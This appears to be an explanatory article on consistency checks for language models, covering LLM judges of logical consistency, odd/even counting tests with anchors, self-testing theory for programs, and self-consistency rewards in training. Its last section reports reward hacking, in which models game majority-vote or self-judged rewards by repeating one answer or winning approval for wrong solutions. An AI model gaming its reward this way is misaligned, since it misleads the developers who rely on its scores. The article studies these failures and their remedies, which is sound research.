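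Researchers tested whether models could spot inconsistencies in GPT-4o's answers to related questions, such as whether carbon dioxide increases or decreases the number of polar bears. Fixed rules classified 48.9% of the answer sets as inconsistent. When GPT-4o judged its own answers, it caught only 39.2% of the inconsistent sets and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the consistent ones. SC-Energy, a small model that the researchers had trained for this task, caught 54.8% and wrongly flagged 18.1%.

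For 1,000 sets with these rates, GPT-4o would flag about 192 of the 489 inconsistent sets and 104 of the 511 consistent ones. The examiner would report a violation rate of about 30% instead of 49%, and 42% of the sets that passed would be inconsistent. About a third of the reported violations would be false, so a violation reported by a judge like this no longer proves that an answer is wrong.

Newer models are better judges. *LogiConBench*, a benchmark of logical consistency, reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95% on earlier datasets, including those by Song and colleagues. It therefore uses harder problems. A program builds sets of two to five logical statements, labels each one true or false and translates them into English. The model must decide whether the labels contradict each other. This benchmark does have an answer key, because the program works out the correct verdicts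 from the logic.

The benchmark covers 14 models from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results for five statements, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Judge | Consistent sets accepted | Inconsistent sets caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 74.9% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.1% | 2.4% |

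Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost everything, so nearly any model would look consistent if Haiku judged it. Claude Sonnet 4 instead rejected most of the consistent sets.

Even GPT-5's error rate could be a problem when contradictions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answer sets are inconsistent. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 would flag 48 of them, along with 205 of the 950 consistent sets, so only about one in five flagged sets would be inconsistent. Ordinary answers may be easier to judge than these artificial statements, but an examiner would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

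In a harder LogiConBench task, models must list every combination of true and false labels that the statements allow. GPT-5, the best model, gave the complete and correct list only 34% of the time on average, even with worked examples. So a model that judges a finished set fairly well may still be unreliable at working out which answers a new check should allow.

Similar errors can affect checks on numbers if a model writes the questions. If GPT-4o writes a faulty negation and the model that reviews it doesn't notice, a forecaster can answer both questions correctly and still fail the consistency check. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written rewordings by hand, but admit that they may have missed some that changed the meaning. The odd and even questions avoid these problems because one fixed pair of prompts works for every list and a program can add the answers.

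## Further checks that expose a consistent error

A model that applies the same wrong rule to both the odd and even counts passes the check that they sum to the list length, whatever the list. An examiner can expose the rule by asking a question that the same mistake affects differently, or by checking the answers against a fact from outside the model.

### Reversing the signs and adding 1

Take a model that treats negative odd numbers as even. For L it answers 3 odd and 5 even, which add up to 8. Reversing the sign of every number gives

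[7, −12, −33, 18, −5, −41, −26, 3]

Changing a number's sign doesn't change whether it is odd, so the correct odd count is still 5. The model now counts only 2 odd numbers, 7 and 3, because 33, 5 and 41 have become negative. Its two answers, 3 and 2, should match, so at least one must be wrong.

The add-one test uses the list introduced earlier, with 1 added to every number in L:

[−6, 13, 34, −17, 6, 42, 27, −2]

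L must have as many even numbers as the new list has odd numbers, and the correct count for both is 3. The model gives 5 for L and 2 for the new list, where it counts 13 and 27 but not −17.

The add-one test catches this rule more often than sign reversal does. Sign reversal misses it whenever a list has as many positive odd numbers as negative ones, because the model then overlooks as many odd numbers in the reversed list as in the original. This happens in about 20% of random eight-number lists and 7% of 64-number lists. In the add-one test, negative odd numbers make the model's even count too high, and negative even numbers make its odd count for the new list too low. Both errors raise the even count relative to the odd count, so the test misses the rule only if the list has no negative numbers, which is true of about 0.4% of random eight-number lists.

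Both tests work because they change what the model's mistake depends on. Rewording the question would leave the signs unchanged. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related difference when logic questions were rewritten either in the passive voice or in ways that changed their logical form, such as replacing "if A then B" with its contrapositive, "if not B then not A". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but was consistent across all versions for only 60.3% of the 350 question families. Its consistency was 26.3 points lower on the hardest logical rewrite than on the passive voice. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the gap was only 1.7 points.

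### Anchors

Neither test catches a model that swaps the labels "odd" and "even". Such a model gives an odd count of 3 for both L and the list with reversed signs. It also gives 5 for both the even count of L and the odd count after adding 1. It passes the check that the odd count and the sum have the same parity, because L has an even length, so the wrong odd count (8 − 5 = 3) has the same parity as the correct one (5). A list of odd length would expose the swap, but all of LLMThinkBench's lists have even lengths.

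An anchor is a question with an independently known answer, added to a set of consistency checks. For example, the list [3] has one odd number. A model that swaps the odd and even labels outputs a count of zero, so it fails this check.

An anchor catches a mistake only if its numbers trigger that mistake. The list [3] would not expose the model that treats negative odd numbers as even, because 3 is positive. The table compares two longer anchors with the two tests on four consistent errors. The sign-reversal column gives the odd counts before and after the signs are reversed, and the add-one column gives the even count of L and the odd count of the new list.

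| Habit | Sign reversal | Adding 1 | Anchor [12, 14], 0 odd | Anchor [−3, −5], 2 odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats negative numbers as even | 3 and 2, caught | 5 and 2, caught | 0, passes | 0, caught |
| Swaps the labels | 3 and 3, passes | 5 and 5, passes | 2, caught | 0, caught |
| Goes by the first digit | 6 and 6, passes | 2 and 3, caught | 2, caught | 2, passes |
| Answers half the list length | 4 and 4, passes | 4 and 4, passes | 1, caught | 1, caught |

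The two anchors together catch all four habits, but very short lists are poor at catching other errors. A model may count two numbers correctly and still lose track in a list of 64, so at least some anchors should be as long as the lists in the test.

The number of anchors needed depends on how often the error occurs. If it affects a share q of lists, the chance that k random anchors include at least one affected list is

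1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Treating negative odd numbers as even gives a wrong count on about 90% of random eight-number lists, so two anchors would expose the error 99% of the time. If an error affects 5% of lists, ten anchors would expose it 40% of the time, and an examiner would need 59 anchors for a 95% chance of finding it.

Anchors are most powerful when combined with relations between answers. If a model labels each number by a fixed rule and passes the add-one test for every whole number separately, its labels must alternate along the number line, so they are either all right or all wrong. Comparing the labels with one anchor, such as the fact that 3 is odd, shows which is the case.

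### Testing a program with its own answers

Computer scientists developed a general theory of such tests in the early 1990s. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to test a program by comparing its answers to random inputs. Their best-known test concerns linear functions, which satisfy

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

*Linear Consistency Testing* summarizes the result that a program satisfying this equation for a large fraction of random pairs is close to a linear function, meaning it agrees with that function on most inputs.

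A program that passes this test may still compute the wrong linear function. Suppose a program should return its input unchanged but doubles it instead. For 3 and 5 it returns 6 and 10, which add up to 16, and for 8 it also returns 16. It passes for every pair of numbers and is wrong on every input except 0. Over the whole numbers, the linear functions are exactly those of the form f(x) = bx, and they all pass the test, whatever the constant b is. For functions of n binary digits, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) points out that 2ⁿ are linear and that passing the test doesn't show which one the program is close to.

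Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, give one tester for a program that should multiply by a particular b and another for a program that may compute any linear function. The tester for a particular b picks a random x between 0 and 2ⁿ and checks that

P(x) + P(2ⁿ − x) = b × 2ⁿ

where P(x) is the program's answer for x. A computer can find the right-hand side without the program, because multiplying by 2ⁿ only shifts the binary digits of b, much as multiplying by 1,000 adds three zeros to a decimal number. That known value is an anchor. The tester for any linear function instead takes the value at 2ⁿ from the program and works out b from it, so it would accept the doubling program.

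Even with the anchor, this equation can miss errors that cancel. If P(x) is 5 too high and P(2ⁿ − x) is 5 too low, their sum is still right. Devadas and Rubinfeld therefore also split random numbers into two random parts and check that the answers for the parts add up to the answer for the whole. Each number has many possible partners, and its error can't cancel with all of them. To have at least a 75% chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs, their tester needs 96 rounds of the first equation and about 709 of the splitting test, or roughly 2,300 calls to the program in total.

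Functions with several inputs need more known values. For a linear function of m numbers, Devadas and Rubinfeld assume m known values, one for each input. Additivity narrows the possible functions to a family, and the known values determine which one is correct.

Testing for odd and even numbers is a special case of testing a program that computes remainders. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes the two tests this requires:

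- In the linear test, the remainders of two numbers must add up to the remainder of their sum. For division by 2, two odd numbers must have an even sum.
- In the neighbour test, adding 1 to a number must add 1 to its remainder. For division by 2, the label must change from odd to even or back.

A model that labels every number even passes the linear test but fails the neighbour test. A model that swaps the labels "odd" and "even" passes the neighbour test but fails the linear test, because it labels 3 and 5 even and their sum, 8, odd. Only the correct rule passes both tests on all whole numbers.

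The neighbour test contains an anchor, so it does not show that relations can prove correctness without one. If a program passes the linear test, adding 1 to a number adds the program's answer for 1 to its answer for that number. The neighbour test therefore requires the answer for 1 to be 1, meaning odd. Checking many random neighbours is safer than asking about 1 alone, since a program might get 1 right and most other numbers wrong.

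The numbers in L allow a linear test, since −7 + 12 = 5. The model that treats negative odd numbers as even labels these numbers even, even and odd, and the model that swaps the labels calls them even, odd and even. Both combinations are impossible for two numbers and their sum.

The linear relation can also correct a mistake. To find out whether 41 is odd, Warmbrand's self-corrector would split it into two random numbers, such as 291 and −250, ask the program whether each is odd, and combine the answers. It would then repeat this with other splits and take the most common result. If the program is right for at least four fifths of inputs, both answers are right at least three fifths of the time, so the vote will almost certainly be correct after enough splits. Unlike voting on repeated answers about 41, this works even if the program mislabels 41 every time. It offers no guarantee for a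 model that mislabels all negative odd numbers, because they make up a quarter of the numbers between −1000 and 1000, and the guarantee allows errors on at most a fifth.

Applying these results to language models requires care because the proofs treat a program as a fixed function, whereas a model can give different answers to the same question. The proofs also establish that a program is right on most inputs, not that it is right on any particular list.

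### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the main options for one list of eight numbers.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal or adding 1 | One more question | Rules that depend on what the test changes | Swapped labels, answering half the length |
| Anchor | One more question and its answer | Any error that affects the anchor | Errors that occur only on other lists |
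| Item-by-item labels | Eight short questions | Mislabelled numbers, if the examiner checks each label | Numbers skipped while counting a list |
| Second model | The same question to another model | Errors the models don't share | Errors they share |
| Counting in code | A few lines of code | Any wrong count | Bugs in the code |

Item-by-item labels show where a mistake lies. If a model labels −7 and −3 as even and everything else correctly, the pattern is obvious, whereas a count of 3 could have many causes. But the examiner has to check each label, because adding up the labels would only reproduce the wrong counts of 3 and 5. Labelling numbers one at a time is also easier than counting a list, so the labels can be right when the count is wrong.

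Comparing answers with a second model takes little effort, but both models may give the same wrong answer, as the multiple-choice studies found. Warmbrand raises the same objection to testing one program against another, because programmers who write the same function are likely to make the same mistakes.

For lists of numbers, counting in code makes the consistency check unnecessary. Warmbrand requires a self-tester to run faster than any correct program for the same function, excluding the tested program's own running time. This condition is meant to ensure that the tester does something other than recompute the answer. Few tests of an odd count could meet it, because counting odd numbers is about as fast as reading the list.

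A user who wants the right count, rather than a measure of the model's ability, can let the model run code. Srivastava and colleagues report that without tools, overall accuracy on BeyondBench fell by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano. These figures cover Sudoku and other hard puzzles as well as lists, so they don't show how much tools help with counting. The model's code could still contain the faulty remainder test that misses negative odd numbers in C and Java. Running the program on [−3] would expose this error.

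### When passing becomes the goal

Developers can use consistency to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score depended only on the odd and even identity, a model could get full marks without counting the odd or even numbers, by answering "0 odd, n even" for any list of length n, such as "0 odd, 8 even" for L.

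Adding more relations could change which shortcut a model uses. Answering 0 and n also passes sign reversal but fails the add-one test, where the answers for L would need to be 8 and 0. Answering half the list length for both counts passes all three tests on any list of even length. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed something similar with mathematics problems. At each training step, they drew 32 replies to each of 16 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and, without an answer key, rewarded the replies that matched the most common answer to each problem. On two training sets, this improved accuracy on separate competition problems about as much as training with correct answers did.

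On a third and harder set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving accuracy gradually. The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. Its replies had become almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that this is an optimal strategy under their reward, because if a model always gives the same answer, its answers always match.

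Whether training on agreement works depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority-vote rewards produced lasting gains only in models with extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its replies converged on a single output. A small Llama model could learn from majority votes only after the researchers had trained it on worked examples of reasoning.

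Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for how a model can learn from its own votes when many of them are wrong. Each training step combines adjustments from many questions, and less than 1% of the change in a model's reply to a question came from that question. Wrong votes on unrelated questions push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes tend to push it in a shared direction.

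To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some correct rewards. Reversing each reward at random with probability ε shrinks the expected adjustment to 1 − 2ε of its original size without changing its direction. With 30% reversed, the expected adjustment is 40% as large, and the measurements agreed with this calculation. When the researchers reversed the same share by a single rule, choosing the longest correct replies and the shortest incorrect ones, the adjustment no longer pointed in the right direction.

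By this reasoning, occasional miscounts would do little harm in training, but consistently treating negative odd numbers as even would push the model in the same direction on every list that contains them. Majority voting has limits even when errors are unrelated. In Wilson and colleagues' full training runs, the model that learned from correct answers still performed better at the end.

One safeguard is to collect the votes before training and keep them fixed, so the model can't increase its reward by changing its answers to agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) uses the same remedy for models that mark objects in video, which could otherwise learn to agree by marking nothing. But a fixed wrong vote still rewards a wrong answer.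 Other methods discard uncertain votes or examine the steps of the reasoning, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these methods' rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

A model that judges whether reasoning is consistent can also make mistakes. *CLARity* (2025) warns that very small judges miss inconsistencies, while larger ones may not know enough to tell sound reasoning from a plausible shortcut. To address this, it first trains the reasoning model to discuss every answer option explicitly, and only later lets that model choose how to reason while a judge monitors consistency.

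Some methods have improved consistency and accuracy together. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, further on negation. Their accuracy rose by between 1.8% and 9.3%, and their consistency on groups of related questions also improved. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat to answer reworded questions consistently, then had people grade the answers. The resulting model gave the most pairs of answers that were both correct and consistent. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a version with ordinary fine-tuning, so the added consistency did not clearly improve accuracy.

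Researchers can also enforce consistency without training. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) compares a model's answers about a statement and its negation, and asks further questions to help settle the answers. This improved both models tested, though the paper recommends independent verification where possible.

Anchors can also help during training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with correct answers and used them only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on other tests was close to its peak at that point. Stopping early avoids the collapse but leaves the flawed reward in place.

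*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) instead put anchors into the reward. Without them, a model that judged its own solutions eventually learned to win approval for wrong ones, for instance by repeating the final answer or declaring it the only logical conclusion. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.
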